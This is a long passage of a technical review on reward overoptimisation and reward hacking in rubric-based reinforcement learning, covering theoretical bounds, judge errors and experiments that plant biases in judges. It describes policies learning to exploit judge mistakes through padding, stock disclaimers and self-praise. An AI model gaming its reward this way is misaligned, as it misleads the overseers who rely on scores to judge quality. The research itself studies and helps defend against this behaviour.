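Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model in which each response's true reward is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses are suitable for any given prompt. There are M comparisons to learn from, and the policy may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. They prove that its average gain in true reward cannot exceed

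σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The attainable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of min{log M, K}, and whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

One half of the proof deals with divergence from the starting policy, under which rewards follow a normal distribution or one no more spread out. For any positive t, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

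The second limit comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about responses outside them, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by no more than about σ√(2 log N), where N is about 2pM in this case.

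Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound. They take roughly √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and pick the highest-ranked response that the divergence budget allows.

If p is 1%, for example, 30,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.6σ, and divergence beyond 6.4 nats does not raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 4.2σ and the maximum useful divergence to 8.7 nats.

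To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For every proxy, they found the highest average reference score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. A straight line in √(log M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. When noise changed a third of the labels, it still explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy, a line in M explained only 57% of the variation, but a line in log M explained 99.0%, almost the same as the 99.2% for √(log M). The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish fast, but weaker evidence that the square root is the right form.

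The result suggests that the divergence budget K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation for no extra gain. Ten times as many comparisons would justify at most another 2.3 nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. Because p is hard to know in practice, the rule can guide how fast the budget grows but not where to set it. The experiment also didn't test the rule directly, because the researchers found each peak using the reference score, which would be unavailable in ordinary use.

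The bound also doesn't predict a decline. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the limit on the gain stops rising. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, more optimisation never does harm, because the proxy score of each response equals its expected true reward given the data. Any policy's expected proxy score therefore equals its expected true reward, and the two rise together. This is the full version of the Bayesian correction that *Embedded Agency* recommends. Neither a reward model trained on preference pairs nor a judge using a rubric is guaranteed to have this property.

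### Tails, and the link between error and quality

Whether quality must eventually fall depends partly on how often the scorer makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true quality plus an error, and distinguishes heavy-tailed from light-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Stock market returns are a familiar example of heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light tail.

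Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, any improvement from milder selection eventually disappears. As the minimum proxy score keeps rising, the average quality of the responses that meet it returns to what it was without selection. An extremely high score is most likely due to an extremely large error, which is unrelated to the response's quality.

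A heavy tail also lets a policy raise its average score while diverging very little from the starting policy. If the policy produces responses that score above some very high level t with a probability of only about c/t, for a fixed c, its average score rises by about c or more, while its divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. A limit on divergence therefore doesn't guarantee true quality.

With light tails and independence, the outcome is the opposite. If quality has no upper limit, it rises without limit as optimisation gets stronger.

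These theorems describe the limit, but quality can rise, fall and rise again on the way to it. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds 10 points to a random 1% of responses. Best-of-25 then improves quality by an average of 1.54, but best-of-200 improves it by only 0.83, because the winner is usually one of a few responses of ordinary quality that received the extra points. Best-of-10,000 picks the best of about a hundred such responses and improves quality by about 2.5, a recovery that an experiment stopping at 200 samples would miss.

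Independent errors, whatever their size, can't make best-of-n worse on average than a single draw, since a better response always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They too prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a result that looks like the weak kind. A revised prompt raised a model's score for matching the expected rationale from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly because the model imitated the rationale's vocabulary, but the model got no better at identifying defects.

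Quality can fall below its starting level under best-of-n only if error and quality are related, so that the responses the scorer overrates most tend to be bad. Kwa and colleagues think this happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They examined two open reward models and found score distributions that were mostly close to normal, with no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for word sequences with exceptionally high scores. If a policy had used the best sequence they found 1% of the time, it would have moved by more than 13 nats and its average score would have risen by less than 0.03. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not cause a lasting decline, so if the errors are light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues infer that they depend on quality. They concede that a better search might have found heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

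An error that averages zero at every level of quality can still cause problems if its size varies with quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for responses more than one point from average, but have errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the near-average responses, because large errors are more common than exceptional quality. Increasingly strong selection therefore ends with responses no more than one point above average.

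A weighted rubric score usually lies between 0 and 1, so if quality is on a similar scale, the error can't have a heavy tail. If best-of-n then lowers quality below its starting level, what the judge overrates must be linked to what makes a response bad. Limited space can create this link, because a sentence written only to satisfy the judge displaces useful content.

### Why training changes direction

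Geometry gives another explanation of why early gains from reinforcement learning can reverse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy reward and the true reward each increase steadily in their own fixed direction through it. Training moves the policy in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, and the policy starts inside the solid, true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

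With one prompt and three possible responses, the solid is a triangle. Suppose A is a bad response that the scorer correctly rates low, B is the best response, and C is a mediocre one that the scorer overrates. Their proxy scores are 0, 2 and 3, and their true values are 0, 3 and 1. The angle between the two reward directions is 60 degrees.

| Stage of training | Probability of A, B, C | Average proxy score | Average true value |
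|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| A has disappeared | 0, 0.40, 0.60 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| End | 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first, training mostly removes A, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once A is gone, the only way to raise the proxy further is to replace B with C, which lowers the true reward. The scorer misjudged B and C from the start, but until then the benefit of removing A outweighed the error. This rise and fall occurs without any noise or heavy tail.

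In larger problems the path can meet many faces and turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy rises more slowly after each turn, which means that the path points further away from the proxy's direction each time. True reward can start falling at any turn, and the risk is greater if the angle between the two rewards is wide.

They also measured how often this happens, using about 30,000 runs in small simulated environments such as grids and branching trees. The optimised proxies ranged from close to the true reward to unrelated to it. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the runs. Because the rewards were random, this figure isn't an estimate for language models, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often causes no reversal even under strong optimisation.

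## How can an incomplete rubric be told apart from overoptimisation?

A rubric's incompleteness exists before any optimisation begins, whereas overoptimisation develops as optimisation proceeds. Overoptimisation can arise from the rubric's omissions, the judge's errors, or both, so a single training run can have both an incomplete rubric and overoptimisation.

Whether the rubric or the judge is at fault is a separate question from whether quality falls from the first step or only after a peak. All four combinations can occur.

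| | Quality falls from the first step | Quality rises to a peak, then falls |
|---|---|---|
| **The rubric is at fault** | The untrained model's answers are already as long as a reader will tolerate, and the rubric rewards only extra content | The untrained model leaves out necessary steps. Training adds them, then keeps adding material nobody needs |
| **The judge is at fault** | The judge accepts any citation as evidence, and the model can already invent citations | The model first learns to give the warnings the rubric asks for, then replaces them with vague cautious phrases that earn the same credit |

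The column shows whether stopping early would help. In the right column, there is a good point to stop, and training beyond it is overoptimisation in the usual sense. In the left column, the untrained model is the best. The row shows what needs repair. A better judge can't supply a missing criterion, and adding a criterion achieves little if the judge marks it as met in any answer that mentions the topic.

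### Why the shape of a curve can't identify the cause

Suppose one rubric checks only whether an answer contains certain facts. A second rubric adds a criterion that the answer contain nothing unnecessary or false, but its judge marks that criterion as met every time. Only the first rubric is incomplete, because the second one's problem is the judge's scoring.

The extra criterion adds the same number of points to every answer. Because GRPO standardises scores within each group, neither these points nor the larger total weight changes any advantage. Given the same random draws, the two training runs would produce identical text, so true quality would follow the same curve in both.

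The difference appears only when a more careful judge marks the answers again. Scores under the fuller rubric drop because padded answers now fail the last criterion, while scores under the content-only rubric don't change. Finding the fault in the content-only rubric takes a judgement of quality that doesn't depend on the rubric. Both tests work by changing one link between the intended outcome and the score, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the result changes.

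### Changing one link without any training

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, did this with human graders. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a recorded human preference, and experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses. On a random 100 of these pairs, two human annotators and a Gemini model each picked the better response, using either the experts' rubric or one that Gemini had written. The table gives the share of picks that matched the recorded preference. Guessing would match 50%.

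| Grader | Experts' rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the experts' rubric lowered the score by 31 points with human graders and 29 with the model. Replacing the human graders with the model lowered it by 9 points under the experts' rubric and 7 under the replacement. These smaller drops are hard to distinguish from chance with 100 pairs. Across all the pairs, seven judge models scored between 22 and 28 points higher when they used the experts' rubrics instead of their own.

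One prompt in the collection asks what 120,000 will earn over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% and calculates correctly beats one that asks. Even a judge that applied this rubric perfectly would choose the wrong response. In another case, the rubric was sound but the judge made an error. The experts' rubric required a complete piece of replacement code, and the judge noted that one response lacked it but chose that response anyway because it explained the problem better.

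The size of the rubric gap partly reflects Zhang and colleagues' decision to keep difficult pairs, including many where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Nobody had optimised a policy against these rubrics, so the experiment measures faults that exist before optimisation.

Other studies have changed one link at a time. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five different judges, keeping the rubrics and training prompts fixed, and the resulting scores varied substantially. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) reports planting known defects in expert-written rubrics and identifying each one from measurements of the rubric alone. It suggests training policies on the clean and damaged rubrics and comparing them as a next experiment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting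 Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants a bias in the judge, and *MetaRubric* (2026) deletes the required content from an answer to see whether the judge still gives credit.

### The same rubric with a stronger panel

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, made the most direct attempt to separate the two faults during training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical prompts that Ryu and colleagues later used, and separately on 19,806 scientific prompts, with rubrics written by language models. In each field they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

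A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers against the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts were not used in training. The training judge and the panel marked the same answers to the same prompts, using the same criteria and formula, so any gap between their scores must come from different verdicts. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

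Comparing average scores would mix errors the judge had made all along with errors that training had taught the policy to use. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that the policy has just started to satisfy in the training judge's view. They test the policy every 25 training steps and calculate

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

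A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but didn't at the previous test. The calculation for one answer to the bicarbonate question would go as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Met at previous test? | Met now? | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes | yes | 3 |
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | no | yes | 3 |
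| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | no | yes | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | no | yes | 0 |

The dose criterion doesn't count because the judge had already credited it. The other three criteria have a total weight of 12, and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 4, so the rate is 4/12, or 33%. A majority rule would also reject the criterion on the patient's values, worth 3, and give 7/12, or 58%. Requiring unanimity therefore makes the measure conservative. The real figures add up the weights over every criterion for 300 test prompts.

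With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

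A rise in the share of new credits that are wrong is better evidence of overoptimisation than a high share at any one point. The policy writes a fresh answer at every test, so some criteria will change from unmet to met even if it has learned nothing, and some of those new credits will be ordinary mistakes by the judge. The untrained model's medical answers give a rough estimate of the share to expect. On those answers, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and 6.8% rejected one that the panel credited. The panel credited about 25% of the criteria, so the judge would have credited about 25 − 6.8 + 10.3, or 28.5%, and 36% of those credits would have been wrong. This is close to the 39% at the start of training, so only the climb to 65% clearly shows that the policy was learning to use the judge's errors.

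The same calculation for the strong judge gives 18% in medicine, in the middle of the observed range. The medical figures are consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' conclusion that a strong judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but they are equally consistent with a judge that makes its usual mistakes while the policy learns nothing about them. In science, the calculation gives about 17% for the strong judge and 43% for the weak one. Both are below the observed rates, which may mean that some exploitation occurs there from early on, or that the criteria that change most often between tests are borderline ones that are hard to judge.

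The weak judge's errors wasted optimisation more than they reversed its benefits. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by halfway through training and was 0.36 near the end, while the weak judge's score kept rising. The trained model still scored much higher on the rubric than the untrained one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using physicians' criteria and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. That is a loss of about a fifth of its gain, although the paper gives the loss as a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The weak-judge run therefore belongs in the bottom right of the table of causes, as judge error with a peak partway through. HealthBench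 is also a rubric and gives most of its points for content, so it can confirm that the weak judge misled training but can't show whether rubrics of this kind measure quality.

### Three kinds of judge error

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these cases into three kinds. The examples below apply their categories to the bicarbonate question.

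| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the formula and the patient's values, and the answer gives only the formula |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer recommends 150 mEq, and the judge credits it with explaining why the first correction is partial |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for about 150 mEq over four hours, and the answer recommends "a cautious infusion" |

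The most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting an answer that had only one of two required elements. Another 21.1% involved checking only that the answer was on the right topic. Failures to count, such as accepting two examples when the criterion asks for three, were rare.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The policy seems to have produced more of the same kinds of error as training went on, rather than new ones. Mahmoud and colleagues think these errors reflect general limits of checking answers against rubrics rather than quirks of a particular model.

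The sorting can't reveal the panel's mistakes. GPT-5.4, a panel member, was instructed to explain in one sentence why the training judge "was fooled" in each case, and a smaller model then sorted these explanations into categories. A case therefore received an explanation even if the training judge was right and the panel wrong.

### The same judges without the rubric

To look for faults in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of judges compare a trained model's answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without. They used the medical policy trained with the strong judge to minimise the effect of judge error.

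The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Excluding ties, the majority verdict changed from the trained model to the untrained one on 304 of 432 prompts. Without the rubric, each panel member individually preferred the untrained model on between 68% and 73% of prompts.

In the comparison without a rubric, judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

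| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers became more complete but less precise, as expected from the budget example, and most of the loss was in conciseness. Their average length grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

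Comparing runs with weak and strong training judges helps to show how much of the loss came from the judge and how much from the rubric. When GPT-5.4 alone rated the answers without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Improving the judge therefore removed more than half of the loss in medicine and about four-fifths of it in science. The remaining loss is a rough upper limit on the rubric's share, because the strong judge also made some errors. On these figures, the incomplete rubric was a serious problem in medicine and a minor one in science, where the weak judge caused most of the loss.

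### Rewarding presence and penalising faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put far more weight on what an answer contains than on its faults. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise faults, by requiring the answer to be free of errors or to avoid particular content, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. A practical reason is that an author can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

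During training, satisfaction of the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the fault criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the rise added 13.4 points to the score and the fall subtracted less than 0.2. The policy could therefore have become considerably worse at avoiding faults with little effect on the score. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without any gain in medical knowledge.

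The evidence linking presence criteria to worse answers is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of presence criteria satisfied. Longer answers contained more errors because they made more claims.

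Longer answers can lower the factual correctness rating even when the error rate stays the same, because the judges' instructions score it by the number of false claims. One or two earn 5 points, three or four earn 3, and five or more earn 1. If an answer with one false claim grows to nearly three times its length at the same error rate, it will contain about three false claims and drop from 5 to 3. A patient may well be worse off with three false claims than with one, but the fall in the rating doesn't mean that training made the model's medical knowledge less accurate.

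Mahmoud and colleagues found a milder reversal on HealthBench prompts, where the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. They link the weaker effect to HealthBench's better balance, since fault criteria carry 22.5% of its weight. That balance can't explain why judges who saw no rubric were less critical, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria. A more likely reason is that answers to those prompts became only two-thirds longer.

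Ryu and colleagues tested the explanation experimentally. Their standard run reproduced the imbalance with a different training judge, with satisfaction of presence criteria rising by 15.0 points and satisfaction of fault criteria falling by 3.2. They then had a language model raise the weights of the fault criteria already in each rubric, sometimes to several times the weight of any other criterion. The trained model's win rate against the untrained one, judged without a rubric, rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and precision fell slightly, from 25.5% to 24.2%. When they instead added precision to the reward, the win rate rose to 68.0%. This suggests that the rubrics' main defect was what they left out, and that giving more weight to the few faults they listed couldn't help much because other faults were making the responses worse.

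### Judges without a rubric have standards of their own

The inference from the second comparison depends on the panel judging quality well without the detailed rubrics. The panel still had general instructions, which listed the five qualities in the table, described an answer with "extreme padding" as the worst case for conciseness, and said that a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had in effect replaced a detailed rubric for each prompt with a general one for all prompts, and the general one mentions the faults that the detailed ones neglect. This doesn't make the verdict wrong, since few patients want padding, but another reasonable set of instructions might weigh completeness more heavily.

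Ryu and colleagues show how much the instructions can matter. One of their models, trained with a variant of the precision reward, wrote answers nearly three times as long as the untrained model's. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues wrote and 88.6% under instructions from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, though only the instructions differed. Ryu and colleagues didn't report results under the second set of instructions for models trained on ordinary rubrics, so their results don't show whether the reversal would hold under those instructions.

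The choice of judge can matter even more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports comparisons made without a rubric in four fields, with three training runs and two judges (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna) in each field. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
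| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges agree with the panel. In science, they disagree with each other almost completely, so a conclusion about scientific rubrics would depend on which judge the researchers used. In writing, and less clearly in dialogue, the trained model wins. Rubric training therefore doesn't make answers worse everywhere, and the evidence for an incomplete rubric is much stronger in medicine than elsewhere.

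Known biases of judge models don't readily explain the medical result. Judges tend to favour long answers, but here they preferred the short ones. They may also favour their own writing. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared clinical specialists with model judges that had no rubric, on the same blinded pairs of answers. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best but differed significantly on the other ranks. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the experts' (−0.20, where 1 would be the same order and −1 the reverse). In the Scale AI comparison, both answers came from versions of one small model outside the panel, so there is no obvious reason for self-preference to favour either. However, the judges in the clinical study also reported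 more extreme differences than the specialists did, which is a reason to trust the direction of the 78.4% more than its size.

Removing the rubric can also make judges less accurate. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a judge on 2,000 pairs of sets of search results that people had compared. The judge agreed with them on 79.3% of pairs with a full rubric and 68.7% without one. Removing only the negative criteria lowered agreement to 72.8%, while making all the weights equal lowered it by 0.3 points. This fits the view that naming faults matters more than fine-tuning weights. These results don't contradict the medical finding, because a rubric that makes a judge more accurate on ordinary results can still fail on answers that an optimiser has shaped to satisfy it. But they do show that a judge without a rubric can't be assumed to be more reliable by default.

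### A panel of models is not the truth

There is also some doubt about the panel's authority in the first comparison, because its members matched expert judgements about as well as the strong training judge did. Mahmoud and colleagues checked all the judges against medical and scientific experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as passed or failed. Each judge received a score out of 100 that averaged how well it identified passes and how well it identified failures. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5.

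By this test, the strong training judge was therefore about as good as the panel. When all three panel members reject a credit the judge gave, their agreement is some evidence that the judge was wrong, but the test gives no reason to assume that the panel is always right. Some of the 15% to 28% of credits counted as "exploited" are probably the panel's mistakes. The rise under the weak judge is harder to explain by panel mistakes, because the panel would have had to become steadily less accurate as training went on. However, the experts had marked answers by older GPT-4 models that had not been optimised against these rubrics, and the panel could be less accurate on answers from models that had been.

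When the panel makes the same errors as the training judge, the exploitation rate counts those errors as valid credits and so understates judge error. In the second comparison, the same errors look like a fault in the rubric. If every judge gives credit for a vague paragraph when the criterion demands a specific explanation, the panel will prefer the trained model's padded answer when it uses the rubric and may reject that answer when it doesn't. A person applying the same rubric carefully might have preferred the untrained model's answer both with the rubric and without it. Telling judge error from a rubric fault would require people to mark the trained model's answers against the training rubric, as Zhang and colleagues had people do for their unoptimised pairs.

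Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy per setting, so their confidence intervals account for variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The medical reversal has since appeared in a separate run by Ryu and colleagues and in all three runs reported in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used a different base model and training judge.

### Held-out criteria and human graders

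One way to avoid relying on a judge's general taste is to score the same answers against good criteria that were not used in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does this with two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set is specific to each conversation and resembles the training rubrics, so its score measures coverage. The other contains criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, and its score measures what the paper calls appropriateness. The same judge, which was not used in training, applied both sets.

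Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. The same judge gave both scores, so the difference must come from the content of the criteria. This result is stronger evidence of a fault in the rubric than a preference judged without a rubric, because it rests on an explicit standard written by physicians, although a model still applied that standard.

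The same run also showed judge error. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the model's answer and the independent judge failed it. A researcher who used only the related judge would still have seen appropriateness fall, but would have underestimated how much.

The paper argues that missing criteria are only part of the explanation. It also points to the formula that adds up the points, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision with many easy extras. Without changing the wording of any criterion, requiring answers to meet groups of criteria jointly recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing, so the physicians' criteria were not simply penalising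 length. Comparing results with and without a rubric can't separate missing criteria from a faulty formula, because removing the rubric removes its criteria, weights and formula together. Such a comparison can show that the rubric's score is a poor guide to quality, but not that missing criteria are the cause.

The same paper gives a further clue by reporting how the reward changed when the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases were edited. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, because the rubric omitted any criterion against one. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about the size of the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. The rubric may have given the recommendation too little weight, or the judge may have kept crediting it after it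 was deleted, and this edit alone can't show which.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, using rubrics that a language model had extracted from published papers. Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of research goals. They also approved 84% of the rubric criteria. The judge that scored plans during training was a frozen copy of the untrained model, so the model improved even with a modest judge.

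The training differed from the medical runs in two ways that bear on incompleteness. A plan earned credit for meeting a criterion only if the relevant part also broke none of seven general guidelines, which covered faults such as overlooked flaws and weak justification. Plans also had a strict length limit, which Goel and colleagues introduced after early runs produced much longer plans. They expected this growth because a longer plan is more likely to satisfy some further criterion by chance, and judges favour length anyway. Their experts compared only the untrained model with the final one, so we can't tell from their verdict whether the length limit, the guidelines or the subject made the difference.

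## How does a model come to exploit a judge's errors?

A judge's error affects GRPO training only if the policy writes a response that triggers it. The undeserved reward then raises that response's score relative to the rest of its group, and the update makes such responses more likely. Later groups contain more of them, so the policy receives the undeserved reward more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that an idealised proof that GRPO raises the probability of success holds for any yes-or-no reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

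This cycle is hard to study in ordinary training because a judge has many flaws at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a weak judge's false credits increased during training, but they couldn't vary one kind of error while holding the others fixed. Other researchers have planted a single error in a judge, changed particular verdicts by hand, or edited a response to see whether its score changes.

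### Adding a known bias to a judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces an environment called CHERRL, in which two judges read every response. One scores it against the rubric, which gives a clean score. The other checks only whether the response has some chosen feature. The policy trains on

biased score = clean score + α × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not),

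where α is 0.5 in the main experiments. Both judges are copies of Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. The policy never receives the clean score separately, but the researchers can follow it throughout.

They planted four biases, which favoured particular words or stock phrases, a tone of blessing or warm farewell, praise for the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. They tested each bias on the medical conversations of HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts, for a total of eight settings. They also did one run on each dataset with no bonus.

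The researchers dated the onset of reward hacking using two measures, each smoothed over five steps: the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of top-scoring responses that have the feature. Onset is the first step at which both measures exceed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 combinations, with gap thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12 and share thresholds from 15% to 30%, and chose the step that came up most often. The earliest and latest results give a range for the onset.

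The gap is 0.5 times the share of all responses with the feature, so a gap of 0.08 means 16% of responses have it. Onset therefore marks the spread of a feature, not a loss of quality. The last column of the table measures quality separately, using the trained policy's score on HealthBench or on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench.

| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (range) | Benchmark score |
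|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | none | – |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Format | – | none | – |

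In six of the eight settings, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. All six runs ended below the scores from training without a bonus, which were 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench. The bonus was the only planned difference, so it probably caused the lower scores, though with so few runs some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The damage varied a good deal between biases. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Self-praise left the policy well below both scores, whereas the lexical and tone biases on HealthBench only prevented most of the improvement it would otherwise have made. Self-praise appeared last on both datasets and did the most harm, so an early onset doesn't mean a large loss.

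### Why some biases take hold sooner

The researchers explain the different onsets by how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training. Using the first 60 steps, they counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, and calculated

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds of the feature among unsuccessful ones.

If 10% of the successful answers and 17% of the others contained self-praise, for example, the ratio would be (0.10/0.90) / (0.17/0.83), or 0.54. A ratio above 1 means the feature tends to come with good answers, so training on the task reinforces it even before the bonus has much effect. If the ratio is below 1, the feature tends to come with worse answers, and part of the bonus only offsets their lower scores. If answers with self-praise scored 0.3 lower on the rubric than the rest, a bonus of 0.5 would leave them only 0.2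 ahead, and the feature would spread more slowly.

Within each dataset, features with lower odds ratios had later onsets, without exception. With three features in each dataset, chance alone would produce this order in both about once in 36 times. However, the highest ratio is only 1.09, so the results are better evidence that features found in poor answers spread late than that features found in good answers spread early.

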